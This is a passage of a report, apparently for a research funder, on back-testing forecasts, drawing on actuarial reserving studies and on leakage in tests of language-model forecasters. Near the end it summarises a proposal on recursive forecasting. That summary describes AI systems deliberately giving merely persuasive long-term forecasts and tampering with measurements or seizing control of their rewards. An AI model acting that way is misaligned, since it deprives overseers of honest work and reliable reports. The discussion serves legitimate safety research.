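Both corrections made the percentiles much more even, but Leong and colleagues tested them on the same years they had used to fit them. Shapland (2019), in *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap & Mack Bootstrap Models*, also objects that to choose the Wang transform's adjustment for the current year, an actuary would have to guess the current position in the reserving cycle. The simpler correction avoids that guess but still depends on the years used to fit it. Leong and colleagues tried to include one upward and one downward stretch of the cycle, so their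 14 years contain only about one full cycle.

### Larger tests, and tests on artificial data

Shapland repeated the back-test with 30,707 sets of claims data, covering 16 types of insurance and nine year-ends from 1996 to 2004. All eight models he tested gave ranges that were too narrow, and the results again followed the reserving cycle. The bootstrap did no better on older cohorts, even though fewer payments remained to predict. It also did no better on the total for all cohorts, as we would expect if the cohorts shared errors.

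He estimates that the bootstrap's standard deviations need to rise by 75.5%. Even then, too many results fall at the extremes, because widening the range doesn't correct an estimate whose centre is wrong. His figures may somewhat understate the problem, because each test needed nine more years of consistent data, and insurers that collapsed during those years probably dropped out.

Adding claims handlers' estimates of what open claims would cost seemed to help, and so did averaging six versions of the bootstrap. But the result for averaging is partly due to hindsight, because half of the weight for the youngest cohorts went to versions whose prior estimates drew on later data.

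Meyers and Shi (2011) ran a smaller test in *The Retrospective Testing of Stochastic Loss Reserve Models*. They chose 50 commercial vehicle insurers with steady premiums and generally good profits, which should have been relatively easy to model. They fitted the bootstrap and a model of their own to data up to 1997, then compared the predictions with payments up to 2006. Both models fitted the past payments of all 50 insurers well but often missed the later ones, so a good fit to the past was weak evidence that a model would predict well. Meyers and Shi attribute the misses partly to overfitting, in which a model learns the noise in its data. The bootstrap estimates 19 quantities from only 55 payments.

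Most of the estimates for those 50 insurers were too high. With data from only one year-end, Meyers and Shi couldn't tell whether something had changed for the whole industry or one model doesn't suit every insurer. They concluded that there might be "environmental changes that no single model can identify", and that insurers need other ways to manage the risk.

A working party of UK actuaries tested reserving models on artificial claims that satisfied every assumption of the models, so any error had to come from the models and the limited data, not from changes in the world. According to Shapland, for triangles with ten rows and ten columns, the artificial claims exceeded the 99th percentile of Mack's model 8.4% of the time instead of 1%. With 100 rows and columns, this fell to 2.1%. The claims exceeded the bootstrap's 99th percentile 2.6% of the time, and larger triangles did not improve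 this. Murphy (2009) quotes the working party's conclusion that Mack's method tends "to understate the chance of extreme adverse outcomes", even when its assumptions hold.

So the models would be somewhat overconfident even in a stable world. But anyone who tested the bootstrap only on artificial data would have missed most of the problem, because such data contain no unexpected inflation or new laws.

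Insurers still don't test their ranges routinely. *Beyond our means* (Liu, Song and Xian, 2026) describes current practice in Australia and New Zealand, where actuaries mostly compare each period's claims with the central estimate. They set the allowance for systemic risk with scorecards and judgment, since past data can't show the effect of events that have never happened. Liu and colleagues propose calculating a range for the next period alone that includes this allowance. An actuary could then start testing the range after one period, without waiting for all the claims to settle. The foundation could do the same with a range for next year's count of successes.

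### Testing methods and the experts who adjust them

Someone choosing between several methods also needs to know which one makes the smallest errors. Actuaries find out by performance testing, in which they apply each method to the data available at a series of past dates and compare its estimates with the outcomes. They summarise the result as a measure of skill:

Skill = 1 − (the method's mean squared error) / (the mean squared error from always using the long-run average)

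A perfect method has a skill of 100%, one that is no better than the long-run average has a skill of zero, and one that is worse has a negative skill. The standard is fairly demanding because the average covers the whole test period, including years that were still in the future when the method made its estimates.

In one case study, actuaries tested several methods on a large US insurer's claims for injuries caused by commercial vehicles, at 20 mid-year dates from 1979 to 1998. The table gives the skill for cohorts that were 42 months old and for the ten latest cohorts combined. "Case estimates" are the amounts claims handlers expect open claims to cost.

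| Method | Skill at 42 months | Skill for ten cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-ladder on payments | 21% | 13% |
| Chain-ladder on payments plus case estimates | 52% | 31% |
| Projection from case estimates alone | 58% | 22% |
| Payments plus case estimates, adjusted for changes in how cautiously handlers set them | 52% | 52% |

At 42 months, the chain-ladder method on payments was barely better than the long-run average, with a typical error of about 3.5% of premiums compared with 4.0%. At other ages it was worse than the average. One reason is that the insurer made a big effort to close old claims, and the faster payments led the method to overestimate future costs.

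The same chain-ladder calculation predicted the number of claims with a skill of 95% to 99% at every age. Claim reporting had stayed stable, while the insurer had changed how it valued and settled claims. So the skill depended at least as much on the process behind the numbers as on the formula. The foundation will likewise find it easy to project a count of successes only if the way promising projects become recorded successes stays stable.

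A fair performance test has to repeat every choice at each past date, including the choice of formula. Otherwise, an analyst who has seen all 20 years can pick the formula that happened to fit those years, and the test will overstate how well the formula would have done at the time.

The same applies to choices made by experts. Actuaries rarely use a formula's output unchanged. They remove odd data points, override factors and decide how much weight to give each method. They can score the formula's estimate and their final one separately, just as the foundation can use its log to score the AI system's probability and the staff's separately. The best way to combine two estimates also depends on how correlated their errors are, as a later section explains.

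The case study tested only the formulas, not actuaries' judgment, and other evidence on that judgment is mixed. Meyers and Shi found that the reserves their 50 insurers had set aside were, on average, closer to the outcomes than either model's estimates. They also mention an earlier study on different data in which a model was more accurate than the insurers. Leong and colleagues report that for 2000 claims across all seven types of insurance, the plain chain-ladder estimate of the ultimate was about right, while the insurers' own first estimate was much too low. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover slightly different payments. Insurers may also have reasons unrelated to accuracy for reporting a high or low reserve.

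The foundation's staff may likewise find that their edits help in ordinary years and hurt in unusual ones, so they should score the edits over several years before deciding whether to keep making them.

### What this means for AI advice

None of these back-tests included an AI system, so mainly the structure of the problem carries over to AI judgments. When one system makes 100 judgments in the same year, they are all subject to the same later events and to the system's own biases. For example, if the government cuts its research budget, many of the projects the system judged may fail together.

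Suppose the system's picks succeed 40% of the time in the long run, but shared error typically moves the rate by 10 percentage points in a given year. With 100 picks from a single year, the observed rate will typically be about 11 points from the long-run rate. With 1,000 picks from that year, it will still be about 10 points away. Spreading 500 picks over five years reduces the error to about 5 points, if the shared errors in different years are independent. A back-test therefore needs many periods as well as many cases. A later section gives the formula for discounting correlated cases.

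Testing five consecutive years may not be enough either. Insurers' reserve estimates for neighbouring years tend to err in the same direction, so a test confined to one phase of the reserving cycle would have given a misleading answer even with thousands of results. The foundation should prefer test periods that include a known disruption, such as a funding cut or a sudden change in researchers' methods.

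The analogy is weakest on how to get those periods. Leong and colleagues could apply the same bootstrap to every year from 1989 to 2002. An AI system may be replaced within a year, so the foundation can't build a long record for one system by waiting. It can ask the current system old questions, but the system may already have learned the answers, a problem the next section covers.

The foundation also has far fewer results. A single project that succeeds or fails can't be placed usefully on a percentile scale, so the foundation must use the count for a whole cohort, which gives it one percentile a year. Leong and colleagues had about 74 a year for home insurance alone. Several funders could pool their results if they kept their logs in the same form, but pooling would not remove errors shared by funders that use the same system.

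The size of the insurers' corrections doesn't carry over to research funding. The 19% and 75.5% figures describe US insurers in particular decades, and part of the reserving cycle seems to come from swings in insurers' pricing, which may have no counterpart in research funding. The insurance results are a good reason to allow for some shared error in AI judgments, but the foundation will have to guess how much until it has results from several cohorts of its own.

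## Testing an AI system on past cases without giving away the answers

Actuaries can back-test the chain-ladder method on old claims because the formula uses only the data they give it. But a language model may have learned the outcome of an old case from its training text, and if it can search the web, it may also find the outcome there. Leakage is any route by which information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the system. A back-test with leakage partly measures recall or search, so its score is a poor guide to how well the system will do on cases that are still open.

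### How the answers get in

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined published tests of AI forecasters and found several kinds of leakage.

The first source of leakage is the training data. Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but they mean it as advice to users, not a guarantee. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Officials had announced the meeting only on 8 November, after the official cutoff. This suggests that a model's denial is weak evidence that it doesn't know something, though it doesn't prove leakage, because the press had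 discussed a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

Web search can also give away the answers. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but website owners often update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of results may also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

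*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often search engines' date filters fail. For 41% of 393 forecasting questions, at least one page from a date-limited Google search directly revealed the answer, compared with 55% for DuckDuckGo. An AI forecaster had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.24 with leak-free pages, hardly better than answering 50% to everything, and 0.10 with pages that leaked heavily. Leakage was also more common for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022 than for recent ones, so it affects long back-tests most. This is probably because older pages have had more time to be updated.

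Questions can also leak their own answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had a similar flaw. The foundation would make this mistake if it tested a system on all the cohort C projects with known results. After one year the only known results are the 8 successes, so a system that answered "success" every time would get a perfect score.

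Questions that researchers write from later news reports have a related problem. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. No one would have asked this beforehand without a reason to expect it. The foundation should therefore avoid writing its test questions from projects' final reports.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

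The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to use only what people knew at the time. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with nine models and 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found that the instruction does not work. If it did, a model would do equally well on questions resolved before and after its knowledge cutoff.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), researchers at Russia's central bank, developed a way to check for the problem without waiting for new outcomes. In *Fake Date Tests*, they gave models the US interest rate, inflation and economic growth on a past date, such as 15 May 2005. They told the models to ignore everything else after May 2002 and forecast one of the three figures a year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same figures but changed the stated date to 15 February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information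 both times, so its forecasts should be about the same.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran this test for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, asking for 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one. They tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, and all three models failed for growth, inflation and interest rates. The gaps between the two sets of forecasts were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008, every model forecast lower values for all three with the real date than with 2030.

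The models' explanations did not always reveal the problem. Kimi-K2 often cited events from after the cutoff, such as the stress in the financial system, but DeepSeek rarely did. For November 2008, DeepSeek reasonably argued that weak growth was a bigger concern than inflation. But when given the same figures with the 2030 date, it treated inflation as the bigger risk. Someone who read only its reasoning for 2008 would probably have found nothing wrong.

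A second version of the test moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, as most back-tests do. All three models failed this version too, but a failure here can have another cause, which Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model asked about 2008 can draw on many details of that period that people knew at the time, but it will have no such background for a date after its training ends. Using this background isn't leakage, but it makes past cases easier than future ones, so a back-test could still overstate how well a system will forecast.

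A model might also fail because it reacts to the date itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing different future dates and found an effect, but it was usually too small to explain the failures. They also warn that passing the test would not prove that a model is free of leakage. The three models date from 2025 and don't reason at length before answering, so newer systems might follow the instruction better. The foundation would have to test whether its own system does.

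### Frozen archives

Replacing the live web with a fixed archive prevents leakage through search more reliably. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used an archive of 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit forums. The questions came from Polymarket, where people bet on events. For each question, the software blocked every post written after a chosen date, usually about three weeks before the market closed.

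Nine openly available models, all older than the events in question, made forecasts both from memory alone and with the ability to search the archive. The difference between the two scores measures what the search added. The memory-only forecasts also help check for leakage, because a model that had learned the outcomes would do very well without searching. None did, and five of the nine scored worse than if they had forecast 50% every time.

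Searching improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the best result, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. Search helped most on sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in detail beforehand. It made forecasts worse on entertainment, where many questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and the models tended to answer "no" without searching, but they often switched to "yes" after reading excited posts by fans. A foundation's archive may contain similar enthusiasm about fashionable research.

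The gains from search would probably be smaller elsewhere. Ye, Dineen and colleagues kept only 216 markets for which the archive contained strong evidence, and they judged the strength of that evidence by how well it supported the actual outcome. On an ordinary question, the evidence available beforehand may be thin or point the wrong way. Because the forecasting period was short, we can also learn little from the results about judgments that take years to check. The archive controls only what a model can look up, so a newer model could still draw on outcomes in its training data.

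Archives also have drawbacks. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a system can find only what the archive's creators chose to collect. A system good at finding unusual evidence therefore gets little credit for it. Someone also has to start collecting before the outcome is known. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded the results of four search services every two days while questions were still open, then replayed them to AI models after the answers arrived. This preserves the original ranking of the results, which no one can reconstruct later. All the models they tested were less accurate than the prediction market.

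### Models with an early cutoff

Researchers can prevent leakage through memory by training a model only on text from before a given date. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and measured how much leakage had inflated the results of a finance test. The models rated 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. With models trained only on text from years before the headline, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.28 percentage points higher. With the 2024 model, which had seen text from after most of the headlines, the difference was 0.33 percentage points. Leakage can therefore be modest where outcomes are hard to memorise, as with daily share prices.

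The main drawback is that these models are weak. Each of Yan and colleagues' models has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On a broad four-option test of academic knowledge, the models they report scored 23% to 24%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters each. Their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language, compared with 69.2% for a model of similar size trained without a date limit. Kelly and colleagues think that more data and larger models would close most of the gap. But the leading AI systems are vastly larger, and models as small as these are unlikely to judge a grant application well.

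Even these models can contain information from after their cutoff dates. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931, yet it had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that their model had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to the library's records, which sometimes dated a journal by the year its first volume appeared, so later volumes passed the date filter. The foundation could make the same mistake if its database dates every document in a file by the day the grant began.

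A simpler option is to use an ordinary model and ask only about events after its release. This is the safest rule because a model can't have trained on text that didn't exist, provided the developer doesn't update it later. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a margin of a few months after the stated training cutoff may be enough, but cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so the two rules often allow nearly the same questions.

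Either way, long delays create a conflict. A ten-year back-test needs a model that is ignorant of the last ten years, and such a model is much weaker than the one in use. At the end of 2026, the foundation has roughly these choices:

| Model tested | Period free of leakage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current system, released in November 2026 | Less than two months | Almost no outcomes yet |
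| General model released in late 2023 | Three years | About three years out of date |
| Small model trained on text up to 2016 | Ten years | Too weak to use as an adviser |

Waiting doesn't remove the conflict, because the training data of the next system will probably include the outcomes the foundation waited for.

The foundation could partly avoid this problem by testing a series of older models, each on events after its release. If the models that did best on one-year outcomes also did best on three-year outcomes, the foundation would have some reason to trust its current system's score on one-year outcomes. No one appears to have tested whether this pattern holds for research funding, and the method would fail if newer systems were better only at short-term forecasts.

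### Predicting the results of experiments

Tests on newly published research come closer to the foundation's problem. *Proof of Time*, described earlier, asked about citations and awards, while *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked what experiments would find. Its 405 questions came from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025. Each question described an experiment and asked for its result as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. The 15 models had no web access, and human experts answered questions in their own subfields.

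The models got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts got about 20%. The best models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but neither was accurate enough to replace the experiments.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They got about 5% right when they thought a result impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% when they thought predicting it was very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% regardless of their confidence. But the models did better on questions that experts had rated as more predictable, so a funder could ask experts which outcomes are predictable and rely more on the AI system's forecasts for those.

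Several of the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025, so the release-date rule can't rule out leakage from papers published earlier that year. The low scores suggest that any leakage didn't help much. Newer systems have since replaced these models and may be both more accurate and better calibrated. The test covers single experiments whose results already existed, and predicting those is a narrower task than predicting whether a three-year project will succeed.

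A clean test of this kind is expensive. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time on the questions. The foundation can run one for less because it already has the applications and follows every project.

### A back-test for the foundation

Suppose the foundation funded cohort A in January 2024, B in January 2025 and C in January 2026. At the end of 2026, only A has a final count, 45 successes out of 100 projects. The foundation can run a fair test on A with a model released before January 2024, and the test should include all 100 projects. It can also run its current system on A, but if that system does better, the foundation won't know how much of the improvement comes from leakage.

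The foundation can use cohorts B and C for an early test of the current system. At the end of 2026, B has 64 projects that have not yet succeeded and C has 92. The foundation asks the system for the probability that each will succeed during 2027, and after one year it can score all 156 forecasts. Based on the development factors, we expect about 18 successes from B and 16 from C. This tests whether the system can tell which unfinished projects will succeed. That is easier to check than how well it chooses among new applications, but it is a different skill.

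For the test on cohort A, the foundation should freeze:

- **The documents:** the application, budget and reviews as they stood in January 2024, without later notes, status labels or revealing file names.
- **The search:** either no web access or an archive of pages saved at the time. For new cohorts, the foundation should save the system's searches and their results from the start.
- **The rules:** the list of projects, the definition of success, the prompt and the model's settings, all fixed before anyone sees a forecast.

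It can then use control questions to look for memory:

| Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Give only the project's title and the team's names | The forecasts beat a simple estimate from the team's past record |
| Ask what happened to the project, and say that the model's cutoff is later than the official one | The model correctly describes a later result |
| Look separately at projects whose outcomes surprised the reviewers | The model does about as well on these as on the others |
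| Change the date on the application to 2030 | The probabilities change substantially |

The last control works less well here than in economics. An inflation rate of 3.5% is plausible in any year, but a research proposal from 2024 may look out of date in 2030, and a model could reasonably lower its forecast for that reason. The foundation should check whether showing the model the real date raises its probabilities for projects that later succeeded and lowers them for projects that later failed.

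None of these controls reliably detects hindsight about a whole field. A model's training data may contain nothing about a small project but still show that its technique became widely used two years later. Keeping the project's results private doesn't prevent this, so the release date matters even for obscure grants.

A failed control is a good reason to discard the score, but a pass means only that the foundation found no leakage. If the older model passes and its Brier score is clearly below 0.2475, the score for giving every project in A a 45% chance, it could probably tell good projects from bad ones in that cohort, though it might have been lucky. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can do very well in one period by betting everything on a single major event, such as an election. Similarly, a model that favoured one technique could score very well on cohort A if that technique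 happened to succeed, so this test too needs several cohorts. Even then, a good result for the older model is only indirect evidence about the current system, which still needs its own scores from 2027.

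## Checking each judgment against the revision that follows it

The foundation's current AI system has no final scores yet, but staff will revise their estimates every year as results come in. Insurers use such revisions as an early test. Each revision arrives within a year, and some patterns of revision suggest that something is wrong. But a revision can't prove an earlier estimate right, because it is only another estimate.

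### The insurer's yearly check

The claims development result is last year's estimate of the ultimate cost of claims minus this year's. If an insurer expected a cohort of claims to cost 198 million and now expects 205 million, the result is −7 million, which counts as a loss in this year's accounts. Small percentage changes matter. According to the lecture slides *Stochastic Reserving* (Dahms, 2021), the insurer Zurich's 2012 profit from general insurance was 3.6% of its claim reserves, so an upward revision of about that size would have wiped it out. When the reinsurer Converium added $400 million to its reserves for US liability claims in 2004, it lost 35% of its equity and its share price fell by more than half.

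A best estimate already includes everything the insurer knows. If its actuaries expect to raise the estimate next year, they should raise it now. The development result should therefore average zero, and one year's result shouldn't help anyone predict the next.

Mack's formula, described earlier, measures the uncertainty that remains until the last claim is settled. *Modeling the Claims Development Result For Solvency Purposes* (Merz and Wüthrich, 2008) measures how far a chain-ladder estimate is likely to move in the next year, the period that Swiss and EU solvency rules consider. If the yearly movements are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance over the whole period that Mack's formula covers. For example, an estimate that typically moves by 8 in the first of two remaining years and by 6 in the second has a typical total error of √(8² + 6²) = 10.

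At the end of 2026, the foundation expects 54 successes from cohort B and 36 from cohort C. Suppose B finishes 2027 with exactly 54, but C has 32 instead of the 24 expected by then. The second development factor is still (45 + 54) / (30 + 36) = 1.5, so the estimate for C rises to 32 × 1.5 = 48. Its development result is 36 − 48 = −12. A negative result would be bad news for an insurer, but the foundation is counting successes, so here it is good news.

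If B had finished with 48, the factor would have dropped to 1.41 and the estimate for C would have risen only to 45. Because one cohort's results can change the estimate for another, the foundation can't treat the revisions to their estimates as independent tests.

### Three readings of a surprise

An actual-versus-expected test compares the past year's results with what the previous estimate implied for that year. The foundation expected 16 new successes from C in 2027 and got 24. Shapland and Courchene (2023), in *The Actuary and Enterprise Risk Management*, point out that the difference shows the direction and size of a surprise, but not whether chance could explain it, so they simulate a range of outcomes and find the percentile of the actual result.

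C had 92 open projects at the start of 2027. If their outcomes are independent, the expected number of new successes is 16, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, and the chance of at least 24 is about 2%. The true range is wider, because the foundation estimated the factor from only two cohorts and some errors are shared.

Agreement between methods is a poor substitute for this range. In an example from Shapland and Courchene, several methods gave estimates between 3,701 and 3,704 for one year's payments on an old cohort, but the actual payments were 3,069.

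Even when a surprise is too large to blame on chance, the foundation still has to decide what it says about the future. There are three common readings:

| Reading | Successes still to come from C | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Faster reporting: the same successes arrived sooner | 4 | 36 |
| One-off: eight extra successes that say nothing about the other projects | 12 | 44 |
| A better year (for an insurer, a worse one): the whole cohort is stronger | 16 | 48 |

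The chain-ladder method always assumes the third reading. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method assumes the second, because it keeps the earlier estimate for whatever has yet to develop.

Other data can help choose between these explanations. If outside laboratories now reproduce results more quickly, the dates in the log will show it. A one-off may show up as a cluster, such as eight successes all from one laboratory's report. If the whole cohort is stronger, its unfinished projects should also have more preprints and outside users than usual.

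Shapland and Courchene's sample insurer shows how a second measure helps. Its payments on older cohorts were 1.8% higher than expected, but payments plus changes in the claims handlers' estimates were 3.8% lower than expected. Together, these results fit faster payment better than more expensive claims, which the payments alone might have suggested.

### Several revisions in the same direction

*Stochastic Loss Reserving with Emphasis on the Bornhuetter-Ferguson Method* (Saluz, 2014) shows that an insurer can have to raise its estimates several years in a row even when every estimate was the best one available. Managers often blame the actuaries when this happens.

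In the example, a change such as a new law raises the cost of all future payments by 5%. The actuaries know about the change, but their best guess of its effect is 2%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. They can learn the true effect only from payments, which are noisy. With Saluz's numbers, the weight on the new data after n years is n / (n + 4). On average, their estimate therefore rises from 2% to 2.6% after one year, 3% after two and 3.5% after four. The revisions tend to go in the same direction even though the actuaries are using the data correctly.

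Revisions still average zero across all the changes that might have happened, including those smaller than 2%, but the insurer experiences only one of them. Saluz finds that the effect is larger when claims take longer to settle and when the first guess was further off, and that it fades over time.

If three yearly revisions are all downward, the foundation should therefore still be slow to conclude that its system is biased. When each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time. A cut in research budgets could also cause downward revisions several years in a row across every open cohort. The evidence of bias is stronger if the revisions keep going the same way after several unrelated changes, or if staff could have predicted them from information the system already had.

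### Revisions of a probability

The same rule applies to a single forecast. If a system gives a project a 30% chance of success, next year's forecast may be higher or lower, but its expected value today should be 30%. If that expected value is 40%, the system should give 40% now.

The size of the revisions can also be tested. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. Suppose the next forecast is q, which averages p. The average squared revision is then:

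E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

The average fall in uncertainty is:

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

On average, a forecaster's squared revisions should add up to the uncertainty they remove. A forecast that starts at probability p has uncertainty p(1 − p), which falls to zero when the outcome is known, so its squared revisions up to that point should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

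The average total of the squared revisions doesn't depend on how the news arrives. If the forecast stays at 30% until the outcome, the squared revision is 0.49 for a success and 0.09 for a failure, which averages 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If instead an interim report moves the forecast to either 60% or zero, with equal probability, the first squared revision is 0.09 either way. The next squared revision averages 0.24 for projects at 60% and is zero for the rest. Half the projects reach 60%, so the average total is 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21.

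A sum well above 0.21 suggests that the system overreacts to news or loses earlier information, while a sum well below 0.21 suggests that it underreacts. A wrong starting forecast can also raise or lower the sum. If projects given a 30% chance of success succeed 60% of the time, and the system never revises its forecasts before the outcome, the sum averages 0.33. If they succeed 10% of the time, it averages 0.13.

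Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' predictions moved 20% more than they should have. In a large sports betting market, movement and learning were about equal after the researchers removed very rapid price changes that looked like noise.

The foundation can use this test before the outcomes are known. If 100 projects start at 30% and their average uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.18 in a year, the squared revisions for that year should average 0.03.

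This check needs many projects. A low sum from one project proves nothing, because good news can arrive in tiny steps. For example, a candidate who will win unless they make a gaffe becomes slightly more likely to win with each quiet day, and the squares of those steps add up to almost nothing. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the squared revisions across all cases total at least 3. That takes about 15 resolved projects that started at 30%, and more if the same events affect many of them.

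Noise is a bigger problem for AI systems, which may give different answers to the same question. Suppose each answer has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Asking every month for three years would add about 0.18 to the sum, nearly doubling it. Asking every quarter and averaging ten answers each time would add less than 0.01.

A revision caused by a new model can also be mistaken for one caused by new evidence. Suppose the 2026 system gave a project 30% and its 2027 replacement gives 50%. If the old system gives 35% when staff show it the new documents, only 5 of the 20 points come from the evidence. The test on squared revisions makes sense only for those 5 points, so the foundation should keep access to the old system for as long as it can.

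### How AI systems revise

Tests on AI systems have found errors in both directions. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports that language models' starting beliefs consistently predicted their revisions, because their reasoning tended to move them further towards the view they already held.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite. They asked five leading models to choose batches of experiments in areas such as protein design and catalysis, with outcomes taken from seven sets of existing results. An AI judge read the models' reasoning and estimated what they believed at each step. All five models overreacted to new data, mostly when they saw the first results. The researchers corrected for noise in the measured beliefs, which would otherwise make even a perfectly rational forecaster appear to overreact.

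The difference probably comes from the task. Akke and colleagues note that earlier studies found entrenchment when models had plenty of background knowledge but no new data. A foundation's system may therefore become more confident for no good reason when asked to reconsider an application without new documents, and may revise its judgment too much when given a first progress report. The foundation would have to measure both effects in its own log.

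### Rewarding a system for predicting its next forecast

Revisions might also be used to train a system. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, starts from the worry that an AI system may try hard only on answers that someone will check soon. If developers always reward the system within a month, they can score its short-term forecasts against the truth but must judge its longer-term ones by how good they look. The system might then give accurate forecasts for next week but merely persuasive ones for next year, even if it could make more accurate ones.

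Arun proposes replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on 7 November, the steps are:

1. On 7 August, the system predicts what it will say on 7 September about its 7 October forecast.
2. On 7 September, it predicts its 7 October forecast. The developers reward the August answer according to how well it matches this one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election result, and the developers use that forecast to score the September answer.
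4. On 7 November, the result of the election scores the October forecast.

Only the last step uses the election result, but in theory this rewards accuracy at every step. The October system does best by forecasting the election accurately, so the September system does best by predicting an accurate forecast, and so on back to August. If the August system could foresee a mistake in the October forecast, the October system should be able to avoid it too.

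The method resembles temporal difference learning, a way of training AI systems in which each estimate moves towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current forecast, V(s′) is the next one and α is the learning rate. No outside reward arrives before the election, so r is 0, and later forecasts count in full, so γ is 1. If the forecast goes from 30% to 40% and α is 0.1, training moves the first forecast to 31%. Temporal difference learning is meant to make a system more capable, but Arun mainly wants to give an already capable system a reason to try, and hopes that explaining the rewards to it will help even before any training.

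If the developers penalise the squared difference between each judgment and the next, the penalties are the squared revisions from the previous test. A system that always answers 50% receives no penalty until the final step, when its answer is compared with the truth. Arun therefore considers it essential to measure the truth reliably at the end.

This is a proposal, and the post reports no experiments. Its limits matter a good deal for the foundation:

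- **Biases can compound.** If the system simply can't forecast the outcome well, that weakness enters the chain once. But if each answer adds one percentage point of optimism to the next, a chain of 36 monthly forecasts could add 36 points. Training should reduce this bias, because each step reveals an error, but the foundation may replace the system before its first chain is complete.
- **Forecasts can influence events.** A low forecast might lead the foundation to refuse a project more money, and the project might then fail for that reason. The system would earn a reward for a forecast that helped to make itself true.
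- **Someone can corrupt the measurement.** If friendly laboratories approve weak results, the system learns to predict their approval. Arun also considers AI systems that tamper with the measurements or take control of the rewards themselves.
- **The system has to believe the promise.** If it expects the developers to abandon the scheme, it has little reason to forecast honestly.

The foundation could try a small part of the idea without training anything. It could ask its system for a forecast today and, separately, for a prediction of what that forecast will be, on average, in six months. The two numbers should match, so a gap would immediately show a problem.

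### Consistency checks

That comparison is one example of a consistency check, which tests whether a system's answers to related questions fit together. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten such checks on AI models available that year. They asked each question separately, then measured the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the contradictions. Answers failed if they were at least as contradictory as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

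They also compared each check with the models' Brier scores on two sets of questions that had since resolved, one from forecasting sites and the other from news articles. The table shows five of the checks, with examples for the foundation. A correlation near 1 means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Example | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
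|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of success and failure add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Success by 2028 is no more likely than success by 2029 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | A 60% chance that someone tries to reproduce the result, times a 75% chance that it works if they try, gives 45% for both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
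| Expected evidence | Today's forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts after good and bad news | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The conditional check did best, perhaps because it is hard to pass without a coherent view of how events are related. The expected-evidence check is closest to the rule about revisions, but on this measure it was almost uninformative about accuracy. Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.49.

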